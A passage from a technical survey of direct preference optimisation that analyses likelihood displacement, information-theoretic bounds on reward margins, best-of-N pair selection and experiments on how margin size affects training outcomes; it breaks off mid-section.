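A developer would expect only the result in the top row. The chosen response loses probability in the middle row, and the rejected response gains probability in the bottom row. Yuan and colleagues saw the two responses move together in both directions when they trained on a dataset of summaries. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected summaries both tended to rise with Mistral-7B, and both fell with Llama-3-8B. The rejected response often had the larger gradient, which makes it more common for both to fall.

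The inner product is large when the two responses are similar. In simplified models of text, Yuan and colleagues prove that it grows with the number of tokens the responses share. They also show that the conflict need not occur at every token, since the inner products for single tokens can be small or negative even when the inner product for the whole response is large.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Noam Razin and colleagues call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". Suppose the log-probability of the chosen bread answer falls from −60 to −63 nats and that of the rejected one from −40 to −55. The implicit margin looks good at 1.2, but the chosen answer is now about 20 times less probable. Since probabilities sum to one, the probability taken from these two answers has gone to responses outside the pair. The loss doesn't constrain which ones, so they may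 be good paraphrases or nonsense.

How much this matters depends on where the chosen response came from. Yuan and colleagues worry mainly about chosen responses that are close to ideal, such as a person's demonstration or a stronger model's answer, because the developer wants the policy to produce that text more often. When both responses are samples from a model still in training, they think it is unclear what should happen to either one. Losing the better of two mediocre samples does little harm if a better response replaces it.

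None of the devices described above solves the problem. The sigmoid factor, $\beta$ and the target margin are all part of $C$, which multiplies both changes equally, so for a single pair they change the speed of the movement but not its direction. A larger target keeps $C$ high for longer, which can make a displaced response's likelihood fall further. Deng and colleagues saw a similar effect in their method, where $\beta$ scales both the targets and the log-probabilities. When they raised $\beta$, the typical likelihood of chosen responses fell, while ranking accuracy and win rate rose and then fell. Length normalisation changes the balance because it weights each gradient by the inverse of its response's length. The chosen response's likelihood then rises more easily if it is shorter than the rejected response, and less easily if it is longer, like the yeast answer.

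Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own norm before subtracting. This keeps the probability of the chosen response from falling and that of the rejected response from rising, but only to first order and for one pair at a time. A more common fix adds a term that directly rewards the probability of the chosen response. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) does this with a weight of 0.1, and adds a penalty that keeps the tokens of the rejected response from becoming too improbable.

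Such an anchor can weaken what the model learns about the difference between two similar responses. Adding it with that weight to DPO at the start of training, with $\beta$ at 0.1, makes the step $0.15\,g_w - 0.05\,g_l$ times the learning rate. For the pair in the middle row of the table, the chosen response now rises by 0.35 and the rejected one by 0.30, whereas without the anchor they fell by 0.05 and 0.20. The gap grows by 0.05 instead of 0.15. The anchor keeps the chosen response from falling, but it also raises the rejected one, because the two are nearly identical.

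Responses that resemble each other in this sense can still have a large reward margin. "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide" and "yeast gives off carbon monoxide" differ by one word, and any competent rater would prefer the first. The label is very reliable, but the gradients overlap almost completely. Two answers can also have almost no wording in common and be of the same quality. Choosing pairs by reward margin alone therefore makes the labels more reliable but doesn't ensure that the gradients differ enough for the chosen response to gain probability.

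## Why a larger margin can require distance from the policy

To get a large average reward margin, a developer must draw the chosen responses from a better distribution than the policy, the rejected responses from a worse one, or both. Information theory gives a lower bound on how far these distributions must be from the policy for a given average margin.

### A limit on the average reward margin

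Take one prompt. Let the chosen responses come from a distribution $P$ and the rejected responses from a distribution $Q$, and let $\mu$ be the average reward of the policy $\pi$'s own responses. Assume that rewards under the policy are sub-Gaussian with scale $s$. Roughly, this means that very high and very low rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The exact condition is

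$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{\lambda(r(y)-\mu)}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\lambda^2 s^2}{2} \quad \text{for every number } \lambda$$

Rewards confined to an interval always meet the condition, with $s$ equal to half the interval's length. The average reward margin then obeys

$$\mathbb{E}_P[r] - \mathbb{E}_Q[r] \;\le\; s\left[\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi)} + \sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi)}\right]$$

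The proof rests on the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which relates averages under two distributions. For any function $h$ of the response, $\mathbb{E}_P[h] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|\pi) + \log\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^h]$. Choose $h = \lambda(r-\mu)$ with $\lambda > 0$, apply the sub-Gaussian condition to the last term and divide by $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[r] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda s^2}{2}$$

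This holds for every positive $\lambda$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|\pi)}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|\pi)}$. Applying the same steps to $-r$ bounds how far the average reward under $Q$ can fall below $\mu$, and adding the two inequalities gives the result.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the inequality for a single distribution, as an upper bound on the reward any alignment method can gain. Applying it once to $P$ and once to $Q$ gives the version for pairs. He points out that no algorithm can exceed the bound, which is higher only for a policy whose rewards have heavier tails, because such a policy already produces exceptional responses more often.

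Because of the square root, doubling the reward margin requires four times the distance. Splitting the distance between the chosen and rejected responses reduces the total required. An average reward margin of $3s$ requires at least 4.5 nats if only the chosen responses leave the policy's distribution. If both sides move equally, the minimum is 1.125 nats each, or 2.25 in total.

The required distance also depends on how often the policy already earns the reward. Suppose an answer about bread earns a reward of 1 if it credits yeast and 0 otherwise, and the policy credits yeast in 5% of its answers. Chosen responses that always credit yeast must lie at least $\log 20$, or 3.0 nats, from the policy, while rejected responses that never do need only 0.05 nats. If the policy credits yeast half the time, the minimum is 0.69 nats for each. The reward margin is 1 in both cases. The minimum for chosen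 responses applies to every method of producing them, including prompting the policy with a hint.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a policy solves the RLHF objective exactly, its gain in average reward equals $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences between the new and old policies in both directions. The result follows from averaging the reward formula that underlies DPO under each policy and taking the difference. The paper overstates this result by presenting it as disproving the square-root law. For normally distributed rewards, both formulas give a gain of $s^2/\beta$, so the law's ceiling is exact in that case and merely loose in others.

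### Selecting the best and worst of N samples

The cheapest way to approach the limit is selection. The developer samples $N$ responses to a prompt from the policy, scores them, and pairs the highest-scored with the lowest-scored. If rewards are normally distributed, the results are as follows, with reward margins in standard deviations of the policy's rewards:

| $N$ | Average reward margin | KL on each side, in nats | Largest possible margin at that KL |
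|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.19 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.81 | 2.54 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 1.40 | 3.35 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 3.62 | 5.38 |

Selection gets more than 90% of the reward margin that any pair of distributions could provide at the same distance. The KL column comes from the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The true KL can be much smaller when a policy has few distinct answers. If the policy gives the top-scoring answer a quarter of the time, the KL of best-of-$N$ from the policy never exceeds $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases.

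Monteiro Paes and colleagues found the same efficiency with real reward models. For a small summarisation model and a 7-billion-parameter chat model, they used 10,000 samples per prompt to estimate the highest reward attainable at each distance. Best-of-$N$, with $N$ up to 10,000, reached or came close to that reward at every distance. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it even in the best runs of a hyperparameter sweep. Presumably these algorithms also changed the model in ways that the reward does not measure, which increases the distance without raising the reward. The comparison did not include DPO.

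Each selected response also looks ordinary on its own, because the policy generated it. Best-of-$N$ makes a response at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the policy. For $N = 10$, this raises the response's log-probability by at most 2.3 nats, or about 0.01 nats per token for a 200-token answer. A consistency weight, which averages over tokens, would barely change.

Increasing the margin by sampling more responses from the policy quickly becomes impractical. Going from 10 to 100 samples adds about two standard deviations to the reward margin, and an average margin of eight standard deviations would take almost 20,000 samples per prompt. Selection is also limited to the responses the policy generates. If only one answer in a thousand is right, a batch of 100 has less than a 10% chance of containing a right one. For prompts like that, the developer needs another source for the chosen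 response, or has to accept a pair of wrong answers.

All these reward margins are measured on the scorer's scale, and selection favours responses that the scorer overrates. If true quality and the scorer's errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of the selected margin is error, whatever the value of $N$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, for policies trained on an imperfect reward, the loss depends on the exponential of the scorer's error divided by $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point, so the same error does more damage.

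### Distance that adds nothing to the margin

A large reward margin requires some distance from the policy, but a distribution can be very far from the policy without being better or worse. For example, a faithful translation of the policy's answers into another language would be hundreds of nats away but have about the same quality.

Answers from other models are partly like this. Wang and colleagues measured consistency weights of 0.91 for Gemma's own samples and 0.54 for Qwen's answers, a gap of about half a nat per token, or roughly 100 nats over 200 tokens. This gap is not a KL divergence, because the weight leaves out the probability Qwen assigned to its own text. But if even a tenth of it were real divergence, those 10 nats would allow an average gain of 4.5 standard deviations, more than selection from 10,000 samples provides. Most of the distance to another model's text probably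 comes from differences in wording, layout and length.

Rewriting or editing tries to remove that part of the distance and keep the part that improves the answer. The limit allows this in principle, since a few nats can be enough for a large reward margin, but it doesn't show how to find responses that achieve this.

### What training recovers from selected pairs

Even if a developer has enough compute for a large $N$, the resulting pairs may not be more useful for training. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses this question for reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Its "margin" is the difference between two responses' rewards under the reward function that training recovers, not the reward margin of the data. In DPO, this corresponds to the implicit margin that perfect training would produce.

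They start with a simplified case in which the chosen response is the best of $N$ and the rejected response is a fresh, independent sample from the same base distribution. As the same group had shown for any two independent sources, the recovered reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Let $F(y)$ be the fraction of the base distribution's responses that score no higher than $y$. When no single response is very probable, the recovered gap between two responses $y$ and $y'$ is

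$$(N-1)\,\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

For a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median, the recovered gap is 0.59 when $N = 2$ and 5.3 when $N = 10$. The trained model therefore predicts that the better response wins 64% and 99.5% of the time, respectively. The responses and their true rewards are the same in both cases. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate batch of $N$, the gaps are 2.2 and 19.8.

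The recovered gap thus grows in proportion to $N-1$, much faster than the reward margin of the pairs, which less than triples between $N = 2$ and $N = 10$. The recovered gap also depends only on rank, so it is the same whether a policy's answers are nearly equal or very unequal, provided the scorer can order them.

Most pipelines take both responses from the same batch and always prefer the higher-scored one, so the recovered gap is unbounded, as it is with any fixed labels. In the independent case, the fresh sample beats the best of $N$ in one of every $N+1$ pairs on average, which keeps the gap finite. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for reward models with bounded outputs, the same-batch case approaches the independent one as $N$ grows.

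Larger gaps make estimation error less likely to change a ranking, which helps when there are few pairs, but they also make the comparisons less varied. With large $N$, the chosen response is almost always near the top of the range, and if the rejected response is the worst of the batch, nearly every pair compares an excellent answer with a terrible one. The data then contain little information about the order of the answers in between. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with connectivity, which compares how much two candidate reward functions disagree on the training pairs with how much they disagree on the pairs that matter at test time. One component of connectivity shrinks exponentially in $N$.

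The experiments support the first half of this trade-off better than the second. On synthetic data, large $N$ gave higher accuracy when pairs were scarce, while $N = 2$ did better when they were plentiful, by up to 10 percentage points over $N = 8$ at 131,072 pairs. With answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to UltraFeedback prompts, large $N$ again helped when pairs were scarce, but with more pairs small $N$ only matched its accuracy and never exceeded it. Training on 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$, which needed half as many generated responses but four times as many labelled pairs.

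The formula also implies that the recovered gap between two responses is larger when the base distribution puts more probability on responses that rank between them. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by resampling the candidates before selection with $N = 4$. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved the reward model, and adding high-scoring ones made it substantially worse. On school mathematics problems, adding high-scoring responses also hurt, and removing mid-scoring ones helped. They attribute the mathematics result to the generator's scores already being concentrated near the top of the test range. This explanation is plausible, though they formed it partly after seeing the result.

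These experiments stop at reward models. For DPO, the same formulas lead to a further consequence. If the chosen responses come from $P$ and the rejected ones independently from $Q$, the implicit margin fits $\log(P/Q)$, so the perfectly trained policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the probability ratio between the sources of the chosen and rejected responses to the tenth power. If the chosen response is the better of two samples and the rejected response is a fresh sample, perfect training leads to the policy that best-of-11 sampling produces. With the best of 10 as the chosen response, it leads to best-of-91. Real training stops well short of this solution but moves the policy in the same direction, so pairs with little distance between their sources can still move the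 policy far from where it started.

The exponent also applies to differences in style. Suppose the chosen source has twice the rejected source's odds of opening with a heading, and the two are otherwise identical. Training then multiplies the policy's odds of opening with a heading by 1,024, so a policy that did this in 10% of its answers would do it in 99%. Such habits mostly cancel when both responses come from the same outside model, but not when the chosen response comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from the policy.

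Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, use the same relation in reverse to find the ideal source of rejected responses. They note that some researchers recommend the strongest possible contrast in quality and others recommend minimal differences. In their setting, the chosen responses are samples from the reference policy and the developer has a target policy $\pi^*$ in mind. DPO reaches the target if the rejected responses come from

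$$Q(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, this source is very close to the reference policy. If the target multiplies the reference policy's probability ratio between two responses by 1,000, the rejected source should only halve that ratio. In this setting, the right contrast matches the intended change, and maximising the reward margin would overshoot it. Won and colleagues confirmed on small artificial distributions that DPO recovers the target under these conditions. The formula is of limited practical use, because a developer who could compute $\pi^*$ would not need to train towards it.

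### Coverage and repeated sampling

Another drawback of distance is that pairs from outside the policy may provide little information about the choices the policy has to make. Learning theorists study this as coverage, meaning how well the training responses represent those of the policy that training is meant to produce.

Suppose the target policy would mention yeast in half of its answers, while the policy being trained mentions it in 5%. Two samples from the target policy would differ on that point 50% of the time, compared with 9.5% for two samples from the policy being trained. It therefore takes about 5.3 times as many pairs from the policy being trained to get the same information. This factor is the coverage, and lower values are better. It falls to 1.6 once training has raised the rate to 20%, and it is 250 at a rate of 0.1%.

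*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from one feature to many. In its model, each response has $d$ numerical features, and every allowed policy equals the starting policy multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of those features. Learning means finding the target's weights. Coverage is the smallest factor by which the variation in features among the training samples must be multiplied to match or exceed, in every direction, the variation among the target's samples. It can grow exponentially with the distance between the target's weights and those of the policy that generated the training samples.

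The analysis compares two ways of collecting data. In the offline case, every pair comes from the starting policy. In the on-policy case, each round of training samples a batch of pairs from the current policy, has them labelled, and minimises the DPO loss on that batch. A large enough batch moves the weights closer to the target, where coverage is better, so the next batch of the same size is more informative.

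Write $C$ for the worst coverage within the starting distance $R$ of the target, and $\varepsilon$ for the error one is willing to accept in the weights. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the total numbers of pairs required are

$$\text{offline: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: } \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\,\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these expressions give 100,000 and about 3,900. Poor coverage increases the data that offline learning needs for every gain in precision, but it increases the data that on-policy learning needs mainly at the start. Each on-policy batch must still be at least on the order of $C$. If the starting policy almost never produces the right kind of response, repeated sampling does not begin to improve it.

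The result depends on strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the labels must come from the true preferences. The target must belong to the class of policies described above, and each round must find the exact minimum of the loss. The KL penalty strength $\beta$ must also be about $1/R$. The offline figure is a worst case over starting policies chosen to be difficult. The constants are also very large: taken at face value, with ten features and typical values for the other terms, the guarantee requires batches of more than 280,000 times $C$. The theory therefore offers a reason why fresh samples help, but developers can't use it to decide how many to collect.

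The algorithm measures the implicit margin against the original policy in every round. If each round used the latest policy as its reference instead, the changes would compound. After $K$ perfect rounds, the policy would be the original one multiplied by $\exp(Kr/\beta)$, and it would eventually give only the highest-reward answer.

The offline bound in coverage theory also applies to data from another model, with that model's coverage in place of the starting policy's. If an outside model already writes the kinds of answers that the target would write, both good and bad, its text could be more useful than the policy's own. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of the pairs from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed in advance to vary every feature. Under their assumptions, two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs no longer depends on coverage. The design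 requires computing a distribution over responses for every prompt, which is feasible in their theoretical model but not for real text.

### Pushing down responses that are already improbable

DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, and the effect on the rest of the distribution depends on how probable they were. Language models choose each token through a softmax: every option $i$ has a score $z_i$, and its probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. Training against option $l$ changes the scores in the direction

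$$\Delta z_l \propto -(1-p_l), \qquad \Delta z_i \propto +\,p_i \;\;\text{for every other option } i$$

The other options gain in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the most likely option gains most. Consider four possible next tokens and a step of size 1:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| B | 30% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
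| C | 9% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Token D had almost no probability to begin with, yet pushing it down moved about 8 percentage points to A, mostly from B and C, which were not in the training example. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Pushing down the likely token A instead spreads its probability over the alternatives, which is normally what a developer wants. The step against D is also more than twice as long as the step against A (1.20 versus 0.51), so improbable tokens have a disproportionate influence on the update.

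A rejected response from another source contains many tokens that the policy would rarely generate. Suppressing them achieves little, but each suppression concentrates probability on the outputs that were already most likely. If the policy's most likely answer is wrong, that answer becomes even more likely.

The chosen response offsets part of this. At the first token where the two responses differ, DPO raises the chosen token's score and lowers the rejected token's score by the same amount, and the changes to all other scores cancel exactly. After that token, the contexts differ, so the chosen response has no token in the same context to offset each rejected one. Pairs that share a long opening therefore avoid the squeezing effect up to and including the first differing token, but not afterwards.

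Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe a related pattern in which the probability of rejected responses drops drastically, DPO loses its influence over the chosen responses, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit, while the derivative for the chosen response vanishes.

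This argument is weaker than it seems, because training does not adjust probabilities directly. The two derivatives are equal and opposite when taken with respect to the log-probabilities, and both shrink with the sigmoid factor. The imbalance that Yan and colleagues derive comes largely from using probabilities instead of log-probabilities.

Their toy experiment is better evidence. A small neural network assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four responses serve as correct answers, four as rejected ones, and two never appear in the training pairs. Yan and colleagues imitate on-policy responses by giving them an initial probability of 0.12 and off-policy responses by giving them 0.02. When all eight start at 0.12, the correct answer's probability peaks at about 0.6 and then declines as training continues, and little probability reaches the unseen responses. The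 decline and the shift towards unseen responses are both stronger when some responses start at 0.02, because an improbable rejected response reaches a negligible probability sooner, after which the damaging phase begins.

The unseen responses' much higher starting probability may also explain some of the difference. Probabilities sum to one, so giving each of the eight trained responses a probability of 0.02 leaves 84% for the two unseen ones, compared with 4% in the on-policy case. The decline of the correct answers must also come from the network's shared weights, because DPO could never lower the chosen response if every response had its own free score for each prompt. Real language models share weights far more extensively, so the concern applies to them too. But the effect won't be the same size in real models, since Yan and colleagues say that the toy model amplifies it.

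The theory therefore describes how much distance a reward margin requires and several ways that distance can cause harm, but it gives no way to weigh the margin against the harm. It does not determine whether training on a chosen response that is clearly better but 10 nats less typical of the policy will make the model better or worse. That depends on how much of the distance is due to style, what the rejected response looks like and how long training runs.

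## Experiments that vary the size of the margin

Researchers have varied the reward margin in two main ways. Some sample many responses to each prompt and choose which two to pair, so only the responses change. Others take an existing dataset and train only on pairs with certain margins, which changes the prompts as well. The results seem to conflict on whether large margins help, partly because the studies define the margin differently.

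### The best and worst of ever more samples

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, widened the reward margin using only the policy's own responses. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled up to 400 responses from the starting policy, scored them with ArmoRM, and ran DPO for one epoch on pairs of the highest-scored and lowest-scored response. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reward margins are the values expected if rewards were normally distributed, in standard deviations of the policy's rewards.

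| Samples per prompt | Expected reward margin | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | – | 23.8% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 5.5 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 5.9 | 42.0% |

Going from two samples to five doubled the reward margin and raised the win rate by 13 points. Going from 20 to 400 widened the margin by a further 60% but lowered the win rate by 5 points. The other three policies (another Llama model and two Mistral models) also did better with five samples than with two, by 1 to 9 points, and none of them kept improving as the number grew. Labels on pairs with a wide margin are already almost certain to be right, which explains why the gains level off but not why the win rate falls.

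### Twenty-one pairings of the same samples

To find out which responses caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 samples per prompt and selected seven of them. These were the highest-scored, the lowest-scored, and the five with rewards closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. They built one dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings and trained each of the four policies on every dataset, which gave 84 models.

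In most cases the best pair was $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct it reached 48.2%, 3 points above the usual best and worst of five. A repeat with 400 samples covered 11 of the pairings for that policy:

| Chosen response | Lowest | $\mu-2\sigma$ | $\mu-\sigma$ | $\mu$ | $\mu+\sigma$ | $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 42.0 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 42.3 | 28.4 |
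| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 39.4 | 50.7 | 48.4 | 46.8 | 35.2 | – |

The columns give the rejected response. Across the second row, the chosen response stays the same while the rejected response gets worse, which widens the reward margin from one standard deviation to four. The win rate rises from 35.2% to 50.7%, and three quarters of that rise comes as the margin grows from one standard deviation to two. When the rejected response is then the worst of all 400, the win rate drops by 11 points.

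The size of the margin can't fully explain the drop. In a normal sample of 400, the extremes lie about three standard deviations from the mean, so pairing the highest response with the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ gives a reward margin of about $5\sigma$, as does pairing the one at $\mu+2\sigma$ with the lowest. The first pairing scored 49.1% and the second 39.4%.

Small margins did worst when both responses were very good. Training on the highest-scoring response against one at $\mu+2\sigma$ gave only 28.4%, and the training loss on these pairs hardly changed. One possible reason is that the scorer ranks two excellent answers unreliably. These pairs also teach the policy to avoid a response better than nearly everything it normally writes, which would be undesirable even if every label were correct. Still, none of the 84 models did worse than its starting policy.

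The sweet spot is broader than the paper's title suggests. When the chosen response was the highest-rated one, scores differed by less than a point between using an average rejected response and using one two standard deviations below average. The same pairing of $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ scored 48.2% with 200 samples and 50.7% with 400, so 2-point differences within the sweet spot may be noise.

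Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of only five as the rejected one. They use the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, although under a normal distribution it would on average lie only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. With this recipe, the win rate mostly rose on all four policies as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200. At 400 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when the rejected response was the worst of all 400.

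The gain over ordinary practice is less certain. SimPO's developers had reported a score of 48.2% for DPO trained on the best and worst of five samples from this policy, but Xiao and colleagues got 45.2% when they ran the same baseline. That difference is as large as the headline improvement. Compared with the published results, the new recipe gained 0.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.1 on Arena-Hard.

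### Why the widest pair loses

Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, but their mathematical argument confuses the reward margin with the implicit margin. The expected difference between the highest and lowest of $n$ normal rewards grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. They put this difference inside DPO's sigmoid, which saturates for large inputs, and conclude that the learning signal fades. However, DPO's sigmoid contains the implicit margin, and ArmoRM's reward margins are far too small to saturate a sigmoid anyway.

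If the worst response is easy to recognise, the policy can separate it from the chosen one after a few updates. The implicit margin then grows quickly, and the sigmoid factor shrinks before the policy has learned much else. Consistent with this, the highest-lowest pairs had the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss Xiao and colleagues recorded.

The harm comes almost entirely from the rejected response. With 200 samples, replacing the lowest-scored response with one at $\mu-2\sigma$ raised the win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%. Then also replacing the highest-scored response with one at $\mu+2\sigma$ made essentially no difference (48.2%). This is evidence against reward-model error as the main cause, because the highest-scored of 200 responses is the one the reward model is most likely to have overrated, and using it did not lower the win rate.

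The very worst responses must therefore be unusual in some way. They may be rare failures, such as answers that break off or repeat themselves, and a policy gains little from learning to avoid something it does once in 200 attempts. Its ordinary mistakes hardly appear in pairs made from the best and worst of 200 samples. According to the rank formula for such pairs, a response at the 25th percentile gets an effective reward of −1.6 with five samples and practically zero with 200. Very bad samples may also contain many improbable tokens, which would cause the squeezing effect. Xiao and colleagues' experiments don't separate these explanations.

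The starting policy generated every response in these experiments, so the widest reward margin had a drawback even without text from other sources.

### Gaps in a judge's score

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found a similar rise and fall with responses from many models. They started from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each instruction, they collected four responses from this model and four from a pool of 16 others. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 9, and the reward margin is the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. In each experiment, they trained the model with DPO on 30,000 pairs for one epoch, with $\beta$ at 0.1, and then tested it on six benchmarks covering chat, mathematics, code and reasoning.

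Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 did best. On average, they beat pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.3 points and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.4 points. On Arena-Hard, the differences were 0.2 and 11.8 points. The ranking was the same when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did the scoring.

The groups had the same number of pairs, but they probably differed in more than the size of the gap. A gap of 4 or more requires a rejected response with at most 5 points. Most models in the pool averaged 6 or 7, but one weak model, Phi-3-mini, averaged 3.6. Many of the high-margin pairs therefore probably match a decent answer with a weak model's failure, which is easy to recognise and unlike anything the policy would write. If so, the damage comes partly from which model wrote the rejected responses.

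In another experiment, He and colleagues kept the distribution of reward margins the same and varied the absolute scores. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat training on pairs whose chosen response scored at most 6 by 9.4 points on average, and by 17.1 points on Arena-Hard. This effect was larger than any they found for the margin. In any experiment where the chosen response improves as the margin widens, an apparent effect of the margin may therefore come from the quality of the chosen response.

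This result seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues' finding that, at the same reward margin, pairs near the top of the range did worse than pairs further down. Comparing the responses with what the policy normally writes can reconcile the two results. Tülu's own responses averaged 6.7 points, so a chosen response with at most 6 points is usually worse than the policy's typical answer, and training pulls the policy towards it. In Xiao and colleagues' worst small-margin pairs, the problem was instead a rejected response far better than the policy's typical answer. In both studies, good pairs had a chosen response clearly above the policy's usual level and a rejected response at or below it. A pair needs a certain reward margin to meet both conditions, but widening the margin further doesn't help it meet them.

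The margin also contributed little when He and colleagues added their recommendations one at a time, using 14,000 pairs and averaging over five benchmarks:

| Change | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference data | 40.4 | – |
| Judge scores one response at a time, not two together | 42.2 | 1.8 |
| Moderate reward margins | 42.6 | 0.5 |
| Higher absolute scores | 44.0 | 1.4 |
| Mix of on-policy and off-policy responses | 44.6 | 0.7 |
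| Prompts whose responses have similar scores | 45.7 | 1.1 |

Changing how the judge assigns scores helped about four times as much as choosing pairs by the gap between their scores, although the order of the steps affects how much each one appears to add.

The last step favours prompts on which different models' responses vary little in score. In a separate comparison, training on low-variance prompts gave the best results, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. Such prompts can supply few response pairs with a large score gap. High variance in this pool may just mean that the weak models failed on those prompts.

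### Mixing on-policy and off-policy responses at a fixed margin

He and colleagues also varied where the responses came from while keeping the distribution of reward margins the same. Their best dataset paired one response from the policy with each of four from other models. It beat pairs made only of other models' responses by 1.4 points and purely on-policy pairs, which came last, by 2.6. These differences are modest. Matching the margins also doesn't match the absolute scores, and the pool included 70-billion-parameter models whose responses scored higher on average than the policy's.

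The differences were much larger when the policy's responses were always on the same side of the pair. The table gives averages over Arena-Hard, WildBench (a set of real user requests) and LiveBench (questions with checkable answers). The starting policy's average comes from its scores on the same three benchmarks.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Either source | Either source | 29.4 |
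| Policy | Other models | 23.4 |
| Other models | Policy | 15.9 |
| No preference training | – | 16.9 |

Training gave no benefit when the chosen response always came from another model and the rejected response from the policy itself. According to He and colleagues, this happens because DPO suppresses the model's own outputs and so becomes unstable. That can't be the whole explanation, because every pair in Xiao and colleagues' experiments also had the policy's own output as the rejected response, and all of those models improved.

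The failed run differs in that the source of a response reveals whether it was preferred. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO strongly amplifies every stylistic difference between the two sources, so the policy can lower its loss by learning to sound like other models without learning what makes an answer good. In the mixed dataset, either source can provide the preferred response, so these differences mostly cancel out. Tülu's responses scored 6.7 on average and the other models' about 6.5, which suggests that the two sources were preferred roughly equally often.

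He and colleagues offer a similar explanation, suggesting that the policy exploits superficial patterns. One weakness of the comparison is that the one-sided datasets pair high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones, so their reward margins may also have been wider than the mixed dataset's.

### Selecting pairs with something left to learn

Developers who already have a dataset can only choose which pairs to keep. Some researchers had found that keeping pairs with a large reward margin helps, and others that keeping pairs with a small implicit margin helps. A pair can meet the first criterion and fail the second. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two criteria in a measure called alignment potential, which is the difference between the two margins. Perfect training would make the margins equal, so the difference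 estimates how much the policy still has to learn from a pair.

Since every implicit margin is zero before training, Huang and colleagues replaced it with SimPO's length-normalised log-probability gap:

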